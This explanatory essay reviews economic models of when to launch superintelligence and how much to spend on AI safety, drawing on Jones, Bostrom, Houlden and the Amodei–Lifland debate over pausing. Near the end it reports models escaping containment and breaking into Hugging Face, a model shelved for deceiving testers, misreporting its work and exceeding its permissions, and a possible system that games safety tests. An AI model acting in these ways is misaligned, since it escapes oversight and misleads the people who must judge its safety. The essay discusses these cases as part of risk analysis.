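A successful launch could make people much richer as well as longer-lived. Bostrom's models include this gain in the quality weight, which he often sets at twice its present level. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models income directly, and his figures suggest that wealth alone could not double the quality of life of an average American unless the benefit of extra income shrinks unusually slowly as people get richer. People can also spend some of their income on making AI safer.

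### What a richer year is worth

Economists compare money with the risk of death by looking at how much people give up for a little more safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 less in pay for a job in which the chance of a fatal accident is one in 10,000 lower. Together they give up $10 million and can expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. U.S. government agencies use a figure close to this. It applies to small changes in risk and isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

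Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, divides the $10 million by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average US consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

How much a higher income improves a year depends on the curvature over consumption, θ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Jones gives a year of life the value

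u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and ū is a constant chosen so that a year at today's level is worth 6. Being dead is worth zero. When θ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c.

| Curvature (θ) | Value of a year | Today | At ten times today's income | At unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 | 8.3 | No limit |
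| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With a θ of 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, and with a θ of 3, only a twelfth better. Only in the logarithmic version can higher income double the quality of life, and people would have to become about 400 times richer for that to happen.

This weakens one of the stronger presentist arguments for hurrying. With a 3% discount rate, actual death rates and safety progress of 10% a year, doubling quality raises the now-or-later threshold from 4.8% to 15.6%. If the improvement comes only from income and θ is 2, the threshold can't rise above 7.9%.

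The cap on the value of a year may be too low. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection in a footnote. Someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth could 1,000 years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. New products might raise the cap again, and a survey of what people would pay today can't show by how much. Jones's figures also describe an average American, and poorer people would gain more from extra income.

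### How long to leave a risky AI running

In Jones's first model, a social planner (an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare) can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. The planner decides how long to run it before shutting it down for good.

Another year of running the AI brings people a gain worth 10% of their consumption. It also exposes them to a 1% chance of losing a life that is worth six times their consumption, which is a loss of 6%. The planner therefore leaves the AI on. As people get richer, though, each year of life becomes worth more relative to their spending, and the planner stops when

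value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

In this example the right-hand side is 10, so the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

| Curvature (θ) | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With a θ of 2, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption once living standards have risen by only 57%, and the planner stops much sooner.

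If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of use brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. The loss and gain are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones describes both of his risk figures as "completely made up", but with logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the planner's use of the AI from 40 years to none.

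The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out of the stopping rule, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger. So if the AI only makes people richer, a presentist would reach the same result as a planner who also counts later generations.

### Adopting the technology or never adopting it

Jones's second model compares permanent adoption of AI with permanent refusal, so its results are now-or-never thresholds. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate. All the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption.

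| Curvature (θ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When θ is 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite income raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect how long people live. A tenth television adds little to life for someone who already has nine, but an extra year of life gives her more time for everything she enjoys.

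The last two rows are close to 25% mainly because people would live longer. Discounted at 1% a year, a life with a 1% annual death rate is worth 50 years, and one with a 0.5% rate is worth about 67. That gain justifies a risk of 25%, and income accounts for the few remaining percentage points.

θ therefore matters most when AI raises income without lengthening life. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts measured values of θ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives an acceptable extinction risk of 10% if AI only speeds up growth and 34% if it also halves deaths. Lowering θ from 2 to 1.5 thus doubles the acceptable risk for faster growth alone, but adds only about five percentage points when deaths also halve.

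Jones's planner counts everyone alive at each date, including people born later. His formula subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate, and only the difference, which he sets at 1%, affects the result. A presentist who ignores births and discounts at 1% a year would get the same table.

A presentist, who counts only people alive today, and a planner who also counts future people accept different risks when Jones gives the future more weight. He lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate to −0.45%, so births outweigh discounting. If death rates stay the same, the planner becomes more cautious, as most people would expect, and the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. But with infinite income, half the deaths and a θ of 2, it rises from 30% to 91%. People live longer while births continue at the same rate, so the population becomes much larger, and the planner values every additional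 person. A presentist with no discount rate would accept a risk of only 52%.

harsimony takes this further by letting AI change the birth rate as well. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the version closest to Jones's. It falls to 8% if the planner also cares much less about additional people once there are already many. None of this changes a presentist's answer, because all of the additional people are born later.

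### Adding income to the running example

The table below adds Jones's values for income to Bostrom's lifespans. It uses the constant 2.5% death rate and no discounting, and assumes that consumption grows 2% a year without a launch and 10% a year after a successful one.

| Average years left after a success | Lifespan only | With income, θ = 1 | With income, θ = 2 | With income, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
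| 40 (no gain) | 0% | 32% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 43 (a cure for one major disease) | 7% | 39% | 12% | 9% |
| 60 | 33% | 62% | 37% | 35% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

If a launch defeats ageing, income makes almost no difference to the now-or-never threshold. If it brings only ordinary medical progress, income can be a large part of the benefit, and with logarithmic utility it is most of it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would extend life very far therefore has to take a position on θ, while someone who expects 1,400 years can ignore it. (The bottom figure for θ = 1 also requires growth of 10% a year for many centuries, which nobody should take literally.)

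### If people also grow richer without AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops for good when the planner shuts the AI down. Houlden allows ordinary growth of 2% a year to continue, which makes AI less attractive because people will get richer anyway. The best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the AI is no longer worth switching on.

Houlden also adds a six-month pause before deployment. The AI would bring 30% growth and carry a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

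When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, his original results again favoured pausing in only a few cases, with waits such as five or 13 years. In August 2025 he added a notice that the code behind the table of these results contained an error. The code had searched for the best plan only near its starting point and missed better plans further away. The corrected code finds that a pause is best in some cases where the table shows none, but Houlden left the table unchanged.

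It would therefore be a mistake to treat the zeros in that table as evidence against pausing. Readers could make a similar mistake whenever a short delay does harm but a longer one helps, as with the expected medical breakthrough discussed earlier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to a more basic assumption in much of this literature, that a world without further progress is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero. But their argument concerns technology in general, and doesn't show that launching superintelligence sooner would be safer.

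### A year of science against a year of danger

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, studies a slower version of the same problem. Science improves health and income, but it may also give people new ways to misuse biotechnology. Clancy's model weighs those benefits against the future harms. It has no single launch date, and the danger comes from what people do with new capabilities.

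Clancy gives an example in which better peer review makes science progress 10% faster, so after ten years it is a year ahead. A cheap and dangerous form of genetic engineering that would have arrived in year ten then arrives in year nine. People get a year's progress early, but they also face an additional year of danger.

Jones's stopping rule gives a rough idea of the balance. If a year of science raises consumption by 2%, and a year of life is worth six times consumption, the gain in income makes up for an additional death risk of about 0.33% in that year. For the world's population, that is about 28 million deaths. Better health would raise the figure. (This calculation combines Clancy's example with Jones's value of life, and is not a result from Clancy's model.)

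The additional risk is only one year's worth because the dangerous technology arrives either way. In Jones's adoption model, by contrast, refusing AI removes the whole danger. Which case AI resembles more depends on whether anyone can prevent its launch or only delay it.

### What people would pay to lower the risk

Jones's adoption model takes the extinction risk as fixed, and he names investment in safety as one of its main omissions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much people should pay to make it safer. Its main calculation is "selfish" in that it gives no weight to future generations, so it follows presentist counting.

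Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In response, Americans cut back on economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If a 0.3% risk justified giving up 4% of GDP, a larger one might justify at least as much.

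The comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. People also learned quickly whether precautions against Covid-19 worked, but they may not get such quick feedback from research on the safety of superintelligence.

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. People should pay no more than that for complete success, and less if the money removes only part of the risk.

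The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck make the same comparison in general terms in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, noting that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5% chance of dying than a 5% fall in consumption. With Jones's values and a θ of 2, the chance of dying is nearly six times as bad, because a person with 5% less to spend gives up only her least important purchases.

### The model of safety spending

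To estimate how much spending on safety is worthwhile, Jones has to assume how much it reduces the risk. His basic case has an extinction risk of 1%, which arrives after ten years. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes that the value of a life is $10 million, θ is 2, and people discount later years by 1% a year.

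Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the starting risk or the value of a life is half as large. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations. He varied the extinction risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, along with the effectiveness of spending and the number of years before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

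These amounts appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be mismatched units in the equations. Jones measures the value of survival in years of consumption, but he counts ten years of lower consumption as one. His slides from August 2025 have the same basic case and results.

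The next table repeats the calculation with all ten years of spending included.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's equations | Best yearly spending, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | None |
| 1% | 15.8% | None |
| 2% | 23% | None |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending is worthwhile in the basic case only when the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, it would be worthwhile in about 15% of Jones's simulations, whereas he found 67%. It would still be worthwhile in about half of another set of simulations, in which he allowed risks of up to 10%. His large figures therefore make sense for people who accept the survey's median estimate of 5% or 10%, but not for people who think the risk is 1%, unless safety spending works better than he assumes.

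### Whether people are spending too little

Jones concludes that the world is probably spending too little on AI safety, even from a selfish standpoint. That conclusion doesn't depend on the precise percentages. In his slides, he says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of U.S. GDP. Over ten years, that is about $2,900 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

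The programme would not achieve that at the effectiveness Jones assumes in his basic case, which would lower a 1% risk by only 0.012 percentage points. But that effectiveness is an assumption, and the first trillion dollars spent on a problem usually goes to the most promising work. If the programme removed even a thirtieth of the 1% risk, it would be justified. If the risk were 5%, the programme would be worthwhile even at the effectiveness Jones assumes.

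In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper admirably bold and its analysis simple and transparent, but pointed to huge uncertainty about the inputs. He still thought economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. The input that most needs evidence is how much risk a given amount of money can remove, because without that, people wouldn't know how much to spend even if they knew the exact risk.

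AI companies also have a reason to spend less than the correct amount on safety, whatever that amount is, because they pay for their own safety work while nearly all of the benefit of avoiding extinction goes to other people. Jones asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips used for AI to fund safety research.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about nuclear wars and pandemics as well as AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to future generations. For example, a programme that lowered every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 lives on average, which would be worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life.

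Part of Shulman and Thornley's argument is that a democratic government can't adopt a policy of giving full weight to everyone who might ever live, because that policy could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They give concern for the distant future a supplementary role, and think governments should pay for projects aimed mainly at humanity's long-term prospects if people alive today are willing to fund them. Jones asks how much spending would be best for the people who pay for it, while Shulman and Thornley ask what a government can justify to its citizens, but both start from the value that living people place on their own safety.

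### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

It is consistent to accept a large extinction risk and also to spend heavily on reducing it. A heart patient who would soon die without an operation might accept a 50% chance of dying in it, and still have good reason to pay for a surgeon who can lower the chance to 40%. She would accept the risk because her life would be so bad without the operation, but the amount she would pay for the better surgeon depends on how good her life would be afterwards.

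The long life that justifies a high break-even risk also makes each reduction in risk more valuable. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds 0.4 years to the average life if people have 40 years to lose, and 14 years if a successful launch gives them 1,400.

Jones's values for income lead to the same conclusion. With a θ of 2, his planner accepts a 29% risk in exchange for fast growth and half the deaths. At the same θ, a person with today's income would give up 5.7% of her consumption for the rest of her life to remove a 1% risk of immediate death, and 37.5% to remove a 10% risk. Wealthy people gain little by consuming more and lose little by consuming somewhat less, so extra income is a weak reason to gamble and giving up income for safety is bearable.

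The $10 million figure applies only to small changes in risk, so larger risks need this fuller calculation. Multiplying $10 million by a 50% risk, for example, gives $5 million, which is more than most people earn in a lifetime.

Spending on safety research could also shorten the wait for a safer launch. In the running example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19%. People then live another 910 years on average, the most that any launch date can give at that pace. If more money doubled the yearly fall in risk to 20%, the best wait would be 7.3 years, the risk at launch would be just under 10%, and the average would rise to about 1,059 years. Nobody knows what it would cost to double the pace, or whether money could do it.

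## Plan a pause between capability and launch

Most of the timing models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year. But nobody has a superintelligence to launch yet, and researchers may learn much faster once they have one to study. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two parts in his more detailed model, which he also applies to changes in mortality. The first part lasts until developers have a system they could launch, a point he calls AGI capability, and the second is a deliberate pause before they launch it. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach capability quickly and then be ready to slow down.

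### A burst of safety progress

Before the system is built, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods they hope will work on stronger ones. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his eight scenarios, capability is five years away. The table shows how fast the risk falls at each stage. The last column follows from his equations but is not in his paper. It uses his 2.5% death rate, 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and curvature of 0.26.

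| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before capability | 5 years | 10% | – |
| Start of the pause | 3.6 months | 70% | 2.5% |
| Next stage | 1 year | 25% | 9% |
| Next stage | 5 years | 10% | 20% |
| From then on | No limit | 2% | 45% |

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk. Five years of ordinary safety work bring that down to 11.8%, and the burst then cuts it to 8.2% in 3.6 months. Waiting through the next stage is worthwhile only if the risk is above 9%, so it is best to launch. If the risk starts at 50%, it is still 21% after the burst. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, and the launch carries a 15% risk.

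The next table lists Bostrom's best pauses for all eight scenarios. "Ordinary progress" is the yearly fall in risk before capability and after the early gains are over.

| Years to capability | Ordinary progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
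| 5 | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 5% | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

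Three pause lengths recur (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) because safety progress slows at those points. Across all the risks Bostrom tabulates, including 1% and 99%, a pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when a stage does. His finding that the best pause is often months or a few years long therefore largely reflects the stage lengths he chose. If the burst lasted eight months, the best pause in the 20% example would also last eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 5%.

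The best length of pause also depends on the death rate and the discount rate. With the rising death rate used earlier, no discounting and no gain in quality, the best pause in the five-year scenario grows from 3.6 months to 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 1.3 years to about six years for a starting risk of 50%.

### Why hurry before pausing

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the time until capability, down to zero if that is best. He reports the results relative to the date capability would otherwise have arrived, so "wait −3.7 years" means launching 3.7 years before that date. Counted from today, the best launch date is the same whether capability was due in five, ten or 20 years.

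| Ordinary progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 7.2 years | 10.0 years |
| 10% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.0 years | 9.5 years |

In 34 of the 42 cases where capability is still some years off, the best launch comes before capability would have arrived by default. For example, suppose the risk starts at 50%, ordinary progress reduces it by 5% a year, and capability is 20 years away. At the default pace, people would launch in about 21 years, at a risk of 10%. If they can choose the pace, the best plan is to build the system at once and launch it in 1.3 years, at a risk of 26%.

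Some of this hurry comes from deaths and impatience, which favour an early launch anyway. But hurrying and then pausing makes sense as a single plan only if there is a burst of safety progress just after capability. Suppose instead that safety progress stays at 10% a year throughout and capability is five years away. With a 20% risk, Bostrom's simpler model gives a best launch date 1.1 years from now, so people would still want capability sooner but would not pause when they got it. With a 50% risk, the best date is 8.4 years from now, so people would have no reason to hurry and would pause for 3.4 years. With the burst, the best date at a 50% risk is only 4.1 years from now.

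The case for hurrying also weakens with the climbing death rate and no discounting. At 10% ordinary progress, the best launch date moves from 1.3 to 4.7 years away for a 20% risk, and from 4.1 to about 11 years away for a 50% risk. At the 50% risk, people gain nothing by speeding up a five-year path to capability.

Two further assumptions favour speed. One is that rushing adds danger only through the safety work that people skip. The other is that a system can cause a catastrophe only once people launch it, so the pause itself is safe. In the 20% example, an almost 3% chance that studying the system would kill everyone would cancel the benefit of the 3.6-month pause.

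Developers have already lost control of systems they were testing, though with much smaller consequences. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two OpenAI models escaped containment in 2026, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A pause before launch would mean keeping a far more capable system in similar test environments for months or years.

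### Launching when the tests allow it

In the models so far, people know the risk and choose a launch date. In practice they would be unsure of the risk, and tests could change their estimate. Bostrom models this with seven possible starting risks, from 1% to 99%, that the decision-maker considers equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk therefore passes nine times out of ten.

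For a system that exists today, the first test comes after about two months of the burst, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to 24%, while failing raises it to 64%. One test is weak evidence, and there are only two in the first 1.3 years, but repeated failures would show that a system was very dangerous. At each point the decision-maker launches or waits, depending on the results so far.

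Tests let people treat safe and dangerous systems differently. If capability is five years away and ordinary progress is 10%, the average pause before launch under Bostrom's best policy is 4.7 months when the true starting risk is 1%, 1.3 years when it is 20%, and 5.6 years when it is 99%. Without tests, the pause would be 1.5 years in all three cases. The next table gives the averages over all seven risks.

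| Years to capability | Ordinary progress | Pause without tests | Pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
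| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing shortens the average pause in half of the scenarios. In the second row, it saves about two years because systems that pass no longer have to wait as long as the dangerous ones, but it raises the average risk at launch by 1.5 percentage points. Overall, testing increases expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on.

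The exact figures need some caution because the pauses without tests are longer than expected in five of the eight scenarios, including 3.9 years instead of 1.3 in the first. Only the average risk matters for a fixed pause without tests, and the seven risks average 50%, so these pauses should match the 50% column of the earlier table. Bostrom warns against comparing the two sets of results because the decision-maker is now uncertain, but uncertainty alone can't change the best fixed pause, so the calculations must differ in some other way. He also writes that the seven risks apply at capability, but his figures fit only if the risks apply today, before the safety work that precedes capability. These problems don't affect the general point that tests can justify a longer or a shorter wait.

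The value of testing during the pause depends on whether the results reflect how dangerous the system is. The model assumes that a more dangerous system always fails tests more often. But a system that recognised a test and behaved well until launch could pass no matter how dangerous it was, and people who relied on the results would launch it sooner than if they had run no tests.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

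Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. OpenAI acted on test results in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

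OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This is much like the policy in the testing model, where a failed test leads to more safety work and another test. But OpenAI tested for everyday misconduct, and its results don't measure how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe. The Free Press Journal also calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, so it is weak evidence that companies would usually do the same.

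The case also counts against the assumption in Bostrom's model that safety work continues on an unchanged system, so the risk only falls. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Developers make their systems more capable while they work on safety, and the new abilities or training methods can undo some of the earlier progress.

### How fast safety might improve

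Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a burst but no data on its size. All eight of his scenarios have the same burst, with the risk falling at 70% and then 25% a year, so his tables don't show how a different burst would change the results. If the risk fell at 40% a year at first instead of 70%, the best pause in the 20% example would roughly double, from 3.6 months to seven.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This gives some support to the idea that researchers learn most from a system they can examine. But he was talking about models that already exist, years before any superintelligence in most of Bostrom's scenarios. If researchers can learn that much now, safety progress before capability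 may be faster than Bostrom assumes, and there would be less reason to rush through that period.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes about future AI development, is much less optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems.

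To bring a 20% risk down to 1% in two years, safety work would have to remove 78% of the remaining risk each year. That is faster than Bostrom's burst, and it would have to continue for nearly seven times as long. If safety work removed 25% a year, the same reduction would take about ten years, and at 10% a year it would take about 28. Amodei could still be right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, since a fall from 20% to 10% is a large reduction, but few people would call a 10% risk very small.

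In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also writes that the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that treating it as fixed, like the odds of a dice roll, is a mistake. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but objects that Amodei merely asserts that good choices can make it very small. The objection matters for these models because r describes how much safety work achieves, and confidence that developers will work carefully is not an estimate of r.

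These are judgements by people close to the field, not measurements of how fast extinction risk falls. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users, but they would need a further argument to conclude from a fall in that rate that a superintelligence is less likely to kill everyone. Until there is such an argument, the yearly rates in the tables are best read as hypothetical.

### What "an extra year or two" has to achieve

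*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. It did not propose stopping model training. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

The one-year test shows how much the risk must fall for people alive today to gain from such a delay. The table uses the actual, slowly rising death rate, a 1,400-year lifespan after a success, and no discounting.

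| Risk without a delay | Fall needed for one year | Fall needed for two years | Fall needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 points | 1.3 points | Impossible |
| 10% | 0.62 points | 1.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 20% | 0.54 points | 1.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 0.31 points | 0.6 points | 4.1 points |

If Amodei is right about the benefit, a presentist should support the delay at almost any risk that people seriously worry about. A two-year delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile if the starting risk was above about 2.8%. Someone who discounts at 3% a year and expects life to become twice as good would require a larger reduction in risk. If the risk started at 10%, a one-year delay would have to lower it by almost two percentage points.

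The last column applies to a longer plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, with development spread over "maybe a decade or so". About 9% of the people alive today would die in that time. A 20% risk would have to fall to 13% or less over the decade, which requires safety progress of only a little over 4% a year. If the risk starts below about 8%, even removing all of it would not make up for the deaths.

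Amodei wants to slow down before models reach critical capability, while Bostrom wants to reach capability quickly and save the extra time for afterwards. With Bostrom's rates, a year of ordinary progress at 10% would cut a 20% risk by two points, but the first year after capability would cut it by 8.6 points. Both years pass the one-year test, but a presentist who could have only one should choose the later year, provided that the burst of progress after capability is real and the system is safe to study, neither of which the earlier year requires.

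An early slowdown could also hold back medical research, as noted earlier, although Amodei expects progress still to seem fast at the slower pace.

### How a pause can backfire

All of these calculations assume that people carry out the pause as planned. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. In several of them, the pause does not stop the dangerous work. Development might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret. An exemption for national security might shift the work into military projects with less outside scrutiny. Companies might spend their effort complying with badly designed rules that do nothing about the real risk.

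A pause might also make the later launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers held back from building stronger systems, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability, without giving society a chance to adapt to the stages in between. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it mattered. Other risks on the list are political or economic, such as a recession, violent extremism or a powerful enforcement system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

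People alive today can accept a higher chance that a pause backfires if a successful pause would greatly lower the risk of extinction. Suppose a year's pause would lower the risk from 20% to 18% if it went well but raise it to 30% if it went badly. The pause is then worthwhile for them only if the chance of its going badly is below about 12%. If a successful pause would instead lower the risk to 10%, they could accept a 47% chance of its going badly.

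How long a pause can last, and what risks it carries, depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most positive about a leading developer using up its own lead, because that needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in the 20% example, but not the 1.3 years that his model recommends at 50%. A government ban could last longer, but with more danger of militarisation or of lasting too long. An international ban with strict checks could prevent work from moving elsewhere, but if it became permanent, development could not resume in any country.

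Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making AI safe will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan addresses the danger that work moves elsewhere, but it risks pausing too early. Lifland accepts that risk because he doesn't expect a few months at the end to be enough.

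Lifland quotes and disputes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei's own plan, as The Indian Express describes it, starts with independent evaluators working inside AI companies to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek wider coordination. Evaluators inside companies would make it harder to cheat or to comply only on paper, but could do little about companies in countries that refused to join.

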